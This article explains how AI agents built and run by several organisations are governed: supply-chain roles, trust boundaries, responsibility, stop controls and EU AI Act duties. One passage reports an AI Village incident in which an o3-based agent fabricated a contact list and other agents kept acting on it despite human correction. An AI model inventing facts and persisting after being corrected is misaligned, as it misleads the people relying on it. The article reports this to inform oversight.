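# Governing AI systems that several organisations operate together

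## How one AI system comes to be run by several organisations

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems in commercial use are built and run by several organisations. One company trains the underlying model, another runs it on its servers, a third builds a product on top of it, and a fourth uses that product in its own business, where it may interact with a fifth organisation's systems. Governing such a system means deciding who may direct it, who can see what it does, who can stop it, and who is responsible for any damage it causes. Usually no single organisation holds all of these powers and responsibilities, so contracts, technical standards and law have to cover the points where control passes from one organisation to another.

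The problem is greatest with AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools, observe the results and continue until their task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into three parts. The model does the planning. The harness, a layer of software, repeats the cycle of planning and acting and turns the model's output into actions. Another layer, the scaffold, connects the model to tools, files and outside services. A different firm can supply each part.

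A market has developed around that division. Companies can now buy agents through suites such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, build them on frameworks such as Amazon Bedrock Agents, or hire a specialist whose engineers work inside the customer's business and fit the agent to it. A buyer no longer needs its own technical staff to deploy an agent, but it becomes dependent on its supplier, and Reid and colleagues note that this raises further governance questions. Their account of the market is based on conversations with a selection of firms in mid-2026, and the market is still changing quickly.

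### One purchase, many parties

A manufacturer might want software to buy its components. A model developer has trained a large language model, an AI system that produces text and plans from written instructions. A cloud host runs that model on its own machines and charges for access. A software vendor writes the harness and scaffold and sells the result as a purchasing agent. The manufacturer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on deployers and on "providers". When the agent tries to buy valves, it deals with a counterparty, here a supplier whose own agent quotes prices and accepts orders. Two more parties are not part of the transaction: an outside evaluator, which tests the agent, and a regulator, which has legal powers over some or all of the others.

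Pactum's agents already negotiate with suppliers on behalf of the retailer Walmart, within fixed parameters, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. Reid and colleagues regard using agents on both sides as a near-term extension of this working system.

The manufacturer is the purchasing agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. The supplier's agent has a different principal, the supplier, which wants a high price while the manufacturer wants a low one. The manufacturer delegates when it gives its agent limited authority, such as to buy valves for up to $20,000, and both the organisation giving the authority and the agent using it remain identifiable. The purchasing agent may in turn delegate a task, such as collecting freight quotes, to a second agent.

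A trust boundary is the line past which an organisation can no longer inspect or control what happens and must rely on evidence or agreement. The manufacturer has an obvious one with its supplier, and less obvious ones inside its own agent. Its purchasing staff cannot retrain the developer's model, and they may see only the records that the vendor's product displays.

### Three arrangements

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common, which gives them three arrangements.

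Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent in the system. The manufacturer would be in this position if its purchasing agent dealt only with its own inventory agent. It could trust both agents because it would know where each came from and what its job was. It could also change an instruction, withdraw a permission or shut the whole system down on its own.

That reach allows someone to end failures, though it does not prevent them. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share one digital environment, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a 93-person contact list in mid-2025. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and every agent that found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.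 A person then stepped in, and the operator later banned o3 from the Village after months of similar fabrications. Reid and colleagues point out that such a ban is a real remedy, but it comes after the damage and applies only on the operator's own platform.

Under federated governance, several organisations each govern their own agents but share rules and infrastructure. An agreement sets out each participant's obligations, how liability is allocated and how disputes are settled. Shared technical systems handle matters such as message formats, identity checks and monitoring. The manufacturer's trust in the supplier's agent is mediated, because it depends on both companies having accepted the same terms and on the framework that supports them. Each company controls its own agents, while the participants together, or a marketplace operator that sets the terms, control what passes between the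 agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine even though it involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, because the International Civil Aviation Organization supplies a common framework. Their AI examples include a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

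In an open environment, agents meet without a common governing framework. The manufacturer is in this position if its purchasing agent finds an unknown seller on the web and starts to bargain. The two sides start out distrusting each other, and any trust has to rest on verification. The manufacturer can restrict its own agent by narrowing its tools, capping its spending, or forbidding it to deal with strangers, but it has no control over the other side. Some organisations may voluntarily adopt common standards for identity or reputation, which Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, but most of the necessary infrastructure is immature. They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents.

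Singular governance plainly describes current practice. The federated category is more developed in theory than in practice, since several of its examples have a human on one side (Walmart's suppliers, the carriers in freight bargaining) or use older pricing and bidding software instead of language models. In the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted, deliberately connecting one agent to another was rare.

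Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a new tier through its own deployment decisions, not because its agents have become more capable. But they also warn that a system designed for a human counterparty may change tier when the counterparty brings in an agent. If the supplier replaces its sales clerk with software, for example, the manufacturer's purchasing agent now faces an agent that someone else governs, even though the manufacturer has changed nothing. A company that wants to know which tier it is in therefore has to keep checking its counterparties' use of agents as well as its own.

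### What a boundary takes away

Two conditions make the line between organisations harder to manage than a line between two departments.

One is opacity. Neither company can examine the design, configuration or current state of the other's agent, and each company's logs, identity systems and monitoring tools cover only its own side unless somebody has connected them. In an illustration by Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent exchange a single record: coffee, quantity 18, delivery date 03-07-2026. This means 18 bags on 7 March to the buyer and 18 crates on 3 July to the supplier. Each company would find a valid order in its own log, so only someone who could compare the two interpretations would see the mistake.

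The other is irreversibility. Once an agent has committed its company to a deal or sent data to another organisation, the company cannot undo this alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a dispute procedure in the contract, or a court, all of which work at human speed. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Negotiations take several days, and partway through, the responsible manager realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it in the company's access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit.

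Every error in that story happened inside the buyer's organisation. If the deal had been internal, the manager could have cancelled it the same afternoon. Because it was with another organisation, the practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process, and in the meantime the seller may have shipped goods or hired subcontractors in reliance on the order. Opacity makes matters worse because the seller's agent could not see the buyer's access system, so it could not notice that the limit had changed.

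These conditions make four governance practices harder. Attribution means establishing which agents and principals caused an outcome, which is difficult when neither company can join its records to the other's. Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts within a mandate from a principal, including when one agent passes a task to another. Oversight means keeping agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene, but some of that activity now takes place on another company's systems. Evaluation means establishing whether the system is fit for its purpose, both before deployment and throughout its use. Neither company can do this alone if it cannot include the other's agents in its tests.

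### The problem of many hands

Blame was hard to assign long before AI agents existed. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, argued that so many government officials contribute to a policy, in such different ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses were to assign responsibility according to hierarchy or to treat it as collective. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and he proposed looking at what each person contributed.

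*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) sets out two tests of individual responsibility. The causal test asks whether a person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome. The volitional test asks whether the person could have done otherwise, meaning that they acted without ignorance or compulsion. Both are harder to escape than people in large organisations tend to suppose. The excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because, if it worked for one person, it would work for each of the others in turn, leaving nobody responsible. Negligent ignorance is no excuse either. An executive who did not foresee a specific blunder is still responsible if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By that standard, a vendor's engineers could not excuse the overspend in the server case by saying that they had never imagined a manager changing this particular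 limit, because long negotiations and changing budgets are ordinary in purchasing.

Blaming only the organisation also has a drawback. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided assigning individual blame, and Thompson argues that such an analysis is an inadequate guide for later decision makers. Yet he concedes that even after everyone has received a fair share of blame, the harm may be larger than all the shares together. He proposes giving named people continuing responsibility for the design of the organisation, so that they find structural faults and correct them or recommend corrections. These overseers need both independence and detailed knowledge, which are hard to combine because insiders have the best knowledge.

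In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing. She listed it as one of four barriers to accountability. The other three were accepting software bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits all four for systems that learn from data, and combines them with a relational view of accountability, which concerns who owes an account to whom.

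Agents that cross organisational lines raise a further difficulty, because Thompson's remedy assumes that somebody has the standing to appoint the overseer. A government or a board has that standing, but the developer, host, vendor, manufacturer and supplier in the purchasing example have no common superior. They would have to create the role by contract, or a law would have to impose it. Reid and colleagues add that some harms have no decisive step, since they arise from many actions that were each reasonable when taken. For deployments within one organisation, they suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding a culprit afterwards. This is close to Thompson's idea, and the case for it looks even stronger where several companies are involved.

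Responsibility, accountability and liability have separate meanings here, although philosophers still debate what distinguishes moral responsibility from related concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes. A party is responsible, in Thompson's sense, when its conduct helped cause an outcome and it could have acted otherwise. It is accountable when others can require it to explain the outcome and put right what went wrong. It is liable when the law requires it to compensate those harmed. The encyclopedia also warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on compensation hides much of what is useful in the broader idea of responsibility.

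In the server purchase, responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different parties. The manager who entered the wrong figure and the engineers who built only one check into the software are both responsible for the overspend. The company's head of procurement may be accountable for it, because they have to explain the order and fix the process. Liability depends on the contracts and the applicable law, and the buyer might well owe the seller the full price even if its software vendor was mostly at fault. An accountability gap exists when several parties have contributed to a harm and nobody can make any of them explain it, correct it or pay for it.

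### The supply chain behind the agent

The three arrangements describe relations between agents and are much less useful for describing the companies behind a single agent. Where a vendor runs the agent or its model, Reid and colleagues treat the vendor and its customer as jointly deploying one agent. They define singular governance as authority over the system, without requiring the organisation to carry out every control itself. This is a sensible simplification for their purpose of studying failures that arise when agents interact.

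In the purchasing example, though, the definition of singular governance groups the developer, cloud host, vendor and manufacturer together, even though they are separate businesses with separate contracts. The developer may replace the model, the host may suspend the service and the vendor may rewrite the harness, and the manufacturer might not find out until its agent starts to behave differently. A company can therefore be under singular governance by this definition and still be unable to inspect, alter or restart large parts of its purchasing agent. The supply chain needs a separate analysis that covers each party in turn.

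## Mapping the parties and what each can see, change and stop

Before several organisations can divide the work of governing an AI system, somebody has to list them all and record what each can see, change and stop. An organisation may have one of these abilities without the others. A cloud host can cut off a model within minutes without knowing what anyone was using it for, and a buyer that sees its AI agent place a bad order may be unable to correct the underlying model.

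In the purchasing example, the manufacturer is the natural party to draw up this map, because it chose the product and its money is at risk. It will need the vendor's help, since the vendor holds the contract with the cloud host. The table below shows a plausible map for an ordinary commercial arrangement, although contracts could change almost any entry.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
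|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model, and the weaknesses it found; live use only if the host shares records | The model, its built-in safeguards and the rules for using it | The host's right to offer the model, within the terms of their contract |
| Cloud host | The vendor's account and volume of use; the text of requests if its terms allow | Servers, access rules and filters | All service to the vendor's account |
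| Software vendor | Its own code, instructions and logs, for all its customers | The harness, the scaffold and the choice of model | One customer's agent, or the whole product |
| Manufacturer | Its budgets and orders, and the records that the product displays | Spending limits, approval rules and the list of permitted sellers | The agent's access to its accounts; the agent itself if the product has a stop control |
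| Supplier | The messages and orders that reach it | Its own agent, prices and terms | Its own side of a deal |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the other parties let it test | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Regulator | Documents and reports that it can demand | The duties of firms within its powers | Whatever the law lets it prohibit |

The entries on stopping need the most care, because a stop control may be missing or may stop too much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. It found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented stop option, and three of these were business products. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. If the purchasing agent ran on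 such a platform, the manufacturer could still cancel the agent's access to its payment system, but the agent might keep messaging suppliers. The map should therefore record what each control leaves running and what else it shuts down.

### Who watches for misuse

In the purchasing example, the vendor's requests go to a cloud host. If the vendor bought access directly from the model's developer, its requests would go to the developer's own service, where the developer could check them for fraud or other misuse. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of several arrangements in which customers reach a model through a cloud host. OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, and ByteDance has reached OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

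When the host serves the model, it handles the traffic. Whether the developer sees any of that traffic depends on the agreement between them, which should also specify who screens the traffic. One company may screen it, both may, or each may assume the other does. The manufacturer cannot tell which is the case from the product, so it has to ask.

Screening customers also has limits. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) wrote that companies selling AI as a cloud service typically made few checks, if any, on their customers' identities or intentions. They suggested "know your customer" checks like those banks use, plus technical monitoring for misuse, but conceded that this monitoring covers only one or two steps of the chain.

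Suppose one of the manufacturer's employees uses the purchasing agent to send suppliers forged documents. The host would see suspicious requests under the vendor's account, because the vendor is its customer. The vendor could trace them to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer could trace them to the employee. If the host suspended the vendor's account, it might cut off every other business that uses the vendor's product. A useful entry for monitoring would therefore list the party that reads the traffic, the party it must alert, and the narrowest cut-off each can make.

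### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues call the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see its accountability horizon. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the firms that those firms deal with, but it may know nothing about the links beyond them. The manufacturer knows its vendor and can probably learn which model the product uses, but it is unlikely to know who labelled the model's training data. The developer knows the host and may have heard of the vendor, but it probably does not know that its model is buying valves.

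Knowing that another company is in the chain also reveals little about its work. A proper risk assessment needs information about how the model was made and what the final user does with it, but this information is usually split between opposite ends of the chain. The developer cannot foresee every use of its model, and the manufacturer cannot examine how the model was trained. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party has enough knowledge and control to assess or reduce the risks reliably, and that risk management is therefore arguably the wrong approach to governing these systems.

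Their argument is conceptual, built from legal and technical literature, and they did not measure how far particular firms can see. It also seems too pessimistic about some purchasing risks. A $20,000 spending limit that the software enforces properly caps the loss on an order whether the cause is a flaw in the model, a bug in the harness or a dishonest seller, and the manufacturer can set that limit without seeing past its horizon. But a spending limit does not stop the agent from disclosing a confidential design during a negotiation. To assess that risk, the manufacturer would need to know much more about the model and the services connected to it.

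The chain may also change from one task to the next. One service's output can determine which service the software calls next, so the full list of participants may become clear only after the task is finished. Relationships between pairs of companies tend to last longer, so the manufacturer could start its map with contracts, then follow the data from a few completed purchases to find companies not named in any of its contracts. Cobbe and colleagues recommend tracking data flows for much the same reason. They also observe that a company that does not know whom it may have to answer to will not know which records to keep.

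### When each party looks after its own component

Modern software development makes this short view more common. Companies assemble products from ready-made components, many of which other firms run as services, and each firm keeps control of the part it supplies. In 2023, Widder and Nafus reported on interviews with engineers about this way of working. Cen and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people take responsibility for the components they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

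Engineers have good reason to focus on their own components. An engineer who maintains software for reading dates, for example, cannot review every product that uses it. This becomes a problem when a fault lies in how components fit together, because every engineer can truthfully report that their own part works.

An AI hiring tool, for example, may combine one vendor's résumé parser, which extracts facts about each applicant, with another vendor's ranking algorithm and a cut-off score chosen by the employer. Sharma and Molamohammadi use this example in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), which reviews the research on AI hiring tools and analyses three laws that govern them. They argue that each part can appear unbiased when tested alone while the combination discriminates. They ran no experiment, so the example shows how this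 could happen but not how often it does.

Two vendors could each produce an honest test report and the employer could still have a discriminatory system. Under the four-fifths rule, a standard in US employment law, a selection process raises concern if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose each vendor supplies one screening stage, and each stage passes applicants from one group at 85% of the other group's rate. Either stage would satisfy the rule on its own. But applicants have to pass both, and 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.72, so the combined process fails.

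Several parties may also supply instructions to the model. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that a language model receives in addition to the user's request and that takes precedence over it. The developer may write one, and companies further down the chain may add their own without seeing what the others have written. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether placing information in the system prompt rather than the user's message changes a model's output. They placed descriptions of 50 demographic groups in one or the other, then asked six commercial models to describe groups of people and to rank them in 40 scenarios about allocating resources.

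All six models showed more bias in their descriptions when the demographic information was in the system prompt, and the gap was wider in larger models. Putting the information there could also move the models' rankings further from those they gave without it. Neumann and colleagues could edit only the layer open to companies that build applications, because the developers' own instructions were secret. Their experiment did not directly test purchasing, and newer models may behave differently, but it shows that the position of an instruction can affect the result even when the wording is much the same.

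The purchasing agent might have instructions from a developer to be helpful, from a vendor to complete deals promptly, and from a manufacturer to be cautious with new sellers. Unless someone can read all three, nobody can predict which one the agent will follow when an unknown seller offers a good price for a quick decision. The map should therefore list each set of standing instructions, who wrote it and who is allowed to read it.

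### How much a buyer can find out

A manufacturer filling in the map will probably start with public documents, which leave large gaps. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 items of information about each of the 30 agents they studied, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% of the companies responded, and only four gave substantive comments.

Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 had no public information. Business products had the largest share of empty entries, 69 of 104, compared with 42 of 96 for chat products. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's published account of a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just the underlying model.

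A company with an empty entry may have run tests and kept the results private, and a large customer could ask for them under a confidentiality agreement. The index also left out agents made for a single field, so a specialised purchasing product would probably not have qualified. Still, the figures suggest that a buyer who relies on public documents will not be able to fill in much of the map.

One of the index's case studies shows why asking the vendor may not be enough either. HubSpot's Breeze product lets businesses create agents by filling in templates, and it automatically selects the underlying model from those OpenAI supplies. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business customer, with neither able to see or control everything the other contributes. The customer cannot inspect the model, nor can the platform anticipate every use.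 A complete map would need answers from the platform, the customer and the model's developer.

Nearly all the agents in the index depended on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Nine of the 30 explicitly let customers choose between model providers, which makes switching easier but does not remove the dependence on a few suppliers.

Cen and colleagues looked for concentration across the wider industry. They began with 36 providers of large models, ran Google searches for each month from November 2022 onwards, and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After removing duplicates and rarely mentioned names, they had a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The most connected 10% of companies held about 80% of the established links between companies. The share was about 86% for computing and hardware,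 and about 85% for models.

These percentages count reported relationships and do not measure market share. A small partnership and a contract worth billions can each count as one link. The search favoured large model providers because it started from them, and private contracts are missing unless somebody wrote about them. Accuracy seems reasonably good. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were fully correct, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four. The manufacturer can use the dataset to discover that two companies are connected, but not to find out what either company can see or stop.

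Each entry in the map needs to identify the model and cloud host behind a vendor's product, because vendor names alone don't show when products share them. The manufacturer might keep a second vendor in reserve, only to discover that both vendors' products use the same model on the same cloud. If its supplier's agent also depends on that model, a faulty update could affect both sides of a negotiation at once.

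### Whether responsibility should follow control

Given the completed table, the obvious way to divide duties is to make each party responsible for what it controls. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, identifies this as the assumption behind existing regulation. The rule is a fair starting point, because a duty can only change the behaviour of a party that can act on it.

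The rule settles many ordinary cases. The vendor should answer for a bug in the harness because nobody else can edit the code, and the manufacturer should answer for setting a spending limit too high. The rule also counts against contracts that separate power from responsibility. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI service providers reserve the right to change or withdraw their services at will, while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens when customers use them. If a developer can replace a model overnight, it is hard to see why the vendor or manufacturer should carry all the responsibility for faults the replacement introduces.

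But an organisation with control over an AI system also needs to know about its risks. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation using a system may be unaware of a risk it is supposed to manage. A company earlier in the chain may know about the risk and keep it confidential, or may not have noticed it. The risk may also arise only when technologies from different companies interact, and so remain hidden until the system is in use. For example, the manufacturer controls whether its agent deals with new sellers, but it cannot use that control sensibly if the developer has not disclosed that the model is easily misled by false claims of urgency.

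The rule is also incomplete when several parties share control. In the server purchase, where a manager lowered the spending limit partway through, the vendor controlled how often the software checked the limit. The buyer controlled the limit itself and could have paused the negotiation before changing it. Either could have prevented the overspend, so the rule points to both, but it doesn't determine who should have acted or how to divide the loss.

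It works worst for harms that come from a combination, like the two screening stages in the hiring example, because there may be nobody who controls the interaction. On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, a review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper notes that most proposed rules for algorithmic accountability assume that some party has power over the system's inputs, structure or outputs, though often no party does.

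If responsibility depends only on the control a company actually has, the company has an incentive to reduce its responsibility by giving up control or declining to look. A cloud host, for example, might decide not to screen requests because screening would make it answerable for what it missed.

Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible. (Microsoft, itself a large cloud host, funded the research, though Reed and colleagues take responsibility for its views.) Including the capacity to prevent harm is an improvement because it covers a host that could easily have screened requests and chose not to. But the four criteria can point to different parties, and the proposal gives no weights for deciding between them. The developer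 may know most about the model's weaknesses, while the manufacturer knows most about the purchases and the vendor is best placed to test the finished product.

When a risk comes from combining components, it is better to name an owner in advance and give that owner the access it needs. The vendor is a strong candidate to own faults between the model, harness and scaffold, because it put them together. No single party combined the manufacturer's agent with the supplier's agent, so the two companies would have to agree on who is responsible for how the agents interact.

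### Signs of a bad map

Once the parties have added duties to the table, they can check it for faults. Some duties will have two owners. This helps when, for example, the host and the developer both screen for misuse, because each may catch something the other misses. It is dangerous when the owners can undo each other's work. If the manufacturer stops its agent after a strange order, and the vendor's support staff mistake the stop for an outage and restart it, the agent resumes buying even though both did their jobs. When owners can undo each other's work, the map has to state whose decision prevails.

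Other duties will have no owner. One that is easily overlooked is telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default practice on disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and business platforms generally left the task to their customers. If the manufacturer assumes that the vendor's product discloses that it is software, the supplier may never be told. Keeping old versions is another duty that can be overlooked. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not retain earlier versions of a model and that employers may not record their settings, in which case nobody can later reconstruct the system that made a decision.

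The hardest fault to notice in a map is a duty assigned to a party that lacks the access to perform it, because the map still looks complete. New York City's law on automated hiring tools places all the obligations on employers, including an annual bias audit, but vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that only 5% of employers posted the required audit reports. Lack of access may not be the main reason, because the law's scope is unclear and employers can define it narrowly. Sharma and Molamohammadi use the term "remediation convolution" for a related problem, in which one party must correct a fault, a different party is able to, and neither is obliged to coordinate with the other. The manufacturer's head of procurement would be in this position if they had to fix the agent's bad orders but could not get the vendor to change the harness.

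A rehearsal is the simplest way to find such faults. The manufacturer can pick a duty, such as stopping the agent on a Saturday night, and ask the named owner to carry it out. A colleague can note how long it takes, whose help the owner needs and what else stops working.

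## Finding the legal duties each party carries

Statutes already assign some of the duties on the map, so the parties cannot allocate these themselves. A contract can settle which company does the work or bears the cost, but a regulator will still hold the company with the legal role responsible. Each company has to work out its role for every system and every use, because the same business can be an ordinary user of one system and have the maker's obligations for another.

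European Union law provides the fullest example of these duties. The AI Act covers AI systems and models, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and financial rules apply directly to some technology suppliers. All of these laws impose duties before any harm occurs. Compensation for harm is a separate subject.

### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Others are systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. A system that buys valves falls into neither group.

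A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Other roles include importers, which bring systems into the EU market, distributors, which pass them on, and providers of general-purpose models. In the purchasing example, the developer is the model's provider, the vendor is the agent's provider, and the manufacturer, which uses the agent, is the deployer. The cloud host has no role of its own, so its duties depend on what else it does. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than these roles allow for.

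Duties on model providers have applied since August 2025, but the high-risk duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set them to start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date, shows that by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards that let a provider presume it complies.

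A system already on the market when the high-risk duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This exemption suits machinery better than agents, because developers often update the model inside an agent and it is unclear whether that counts as a significant change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office, the European Commission's AI unit, is preparing guidelines on the related idea of "substantial modification".

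### Three ways to become the provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without writing any software. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the amended text, lists three ways in which a deployer, distributor, importer or other party can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already high-risk.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
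- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the system becomes high-risk as a result.

The new provider then has much to do before it can use or sell the system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a legal commentary, lists assessing and reducing the product's risks, writing detailed technical documentation, assessing and declaring conformity, adding the CE mark and registering the system in an EU database. It warns that documentation is harder to compile once development is complete. A company that becomes a provider through Article 25 will usually face this difficulty, because someone else developed the system.

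The original provider is no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The amendments also made failure to cooperate punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

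### From buying valves to ranking applicants

If the manufacturer puts its own brand on the purchasing agent and rolls it out across its factories, the rebranding rule doesn't apply, because the agent is not high-risk. The vendor remains the provider and the manufacturer remains the deployer. The manufacturer could be the provider if it had commissioned the agent from the vendor, since a company that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider from the start.

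The personnel department then notices that the agent used to compare suppliers' bids can also compare CVs, and sets it to rank job applicants. According to Mondaq (2026), a site that carries law firms' updates, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat ranking candidates as part of recruitment. The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but under the draft the exemption doesn't cover a specific recommendation or evaluation, because it plays a decisive role.

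Putting a recruiter in charge of the final choice would not change the classification either, because human involvement has no effect under the draft on whether a system is high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The manufacturer also could not avoid the rules by having one agent read the CVs and another score them, because the draft treats linked agents that serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

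The manufacturer has therefore become the provider of a high-risk system. Why it became the provider, and what help it can demand, depend on how the vendor described the product.

| The vendor's description | Why the manufacturer is now the provider | What the vendor owes under the cooperation rule |
|---|---|---|
| For purchasing, with no mention of other uses | It changed the purpose to a high-risk one | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
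| For purchasing, and not to be changed into a high-risk system | It changed the purpose to a high-risk one | Nothing |
| For general business tasks, with no exclusions | It put its brand on a system that was already high-risk | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |

The last row relies on the draft guidelines, which treat a product sold for broad use as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. On that reading, the new label would move the provider's duties from the vendor to the manufacturer, although it made no legal difference while the agent bought valves. The manufacturer would have remained a deployer if it had left the vendor's name on the product and made no substantial modification. But the guidelines are not final, and Data Protection Report gives using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose as an example of changing the purpose, so the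 duties might move because of the new use rather than the label.

The manufacturer is worst off when the vendor has ruled out high-risk use. It has to document and test a product it did not build, and the cooperation rule gives it no right to the vendor's records. Vendors have a reason to add this exclusion to their standard terms, and many probably will. A buyer should check those terms, as well as the lists in the Act, before reusing an agent for a new task.

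### Agreements with component suppliers

The Act also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Companies that offer tools to the public under free and open-source licences are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. Suppliers as well as providers can be fined.

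For its hiring tool, the manufacturer would need such a written agreement with the vendor, and perhaps with the developer and the cloud host. This requirement could entitle the manufacturer to the vendor's help even when the vendor has ruled out high-risk use, because the rule on written agreements has no exception for that case. Yet it would be odd if a vendor could refuse help under one paragraph of Article 25 and owe much the same help under another. The Commission has not yet finished its guidelines on duties along the supply chain, which could settle the question.

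The developer has a separate duty to document how it trained and tested its model and to inform companies that build on it. Reed and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A developer must record known risks of bias in its training data, for example, but does not have to predict how those risks differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London. The manufacturer would still have to test how the model treats its own applicants.

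### What the deployer must do

The manufacturer uses the hiring tool itself, so it has a deployer's duties as well as a provider's. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months.

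Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A company that uses an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people, so it would have to tell job applicants that an AI system is ranking them.

The duty to keep logs covers only logs under the deployer's control. If the vendor holds the detailed record and the product displays a summary, an ordinary deployer might comply by saving the summary. That would be little help in reconstructing a disputed ranking.

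If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. Reed and colleagues regard most deployer duties as duties of care, because a company can meet them even if harm occurs, but they treat the duty to suspend as absolute. A deployer without a working stop control would therefore struggle to comply.

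### Changing the model itself

A company can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying it. The vendor might fine-tune the developer's model, training it further on a smaller set of data such as past purchases. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this makes the vendor the modified model's provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The vendor's duties would then be limited to the modification.

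The Commission's guidelines use computing power as an indication of whether a modification is significant. The law firm Freshfields reports that they presume it is when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, basic steps of arithmetic) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. Mondaq dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission published the original version. The date may be a mistake, but a company near the threshold should check the current text.

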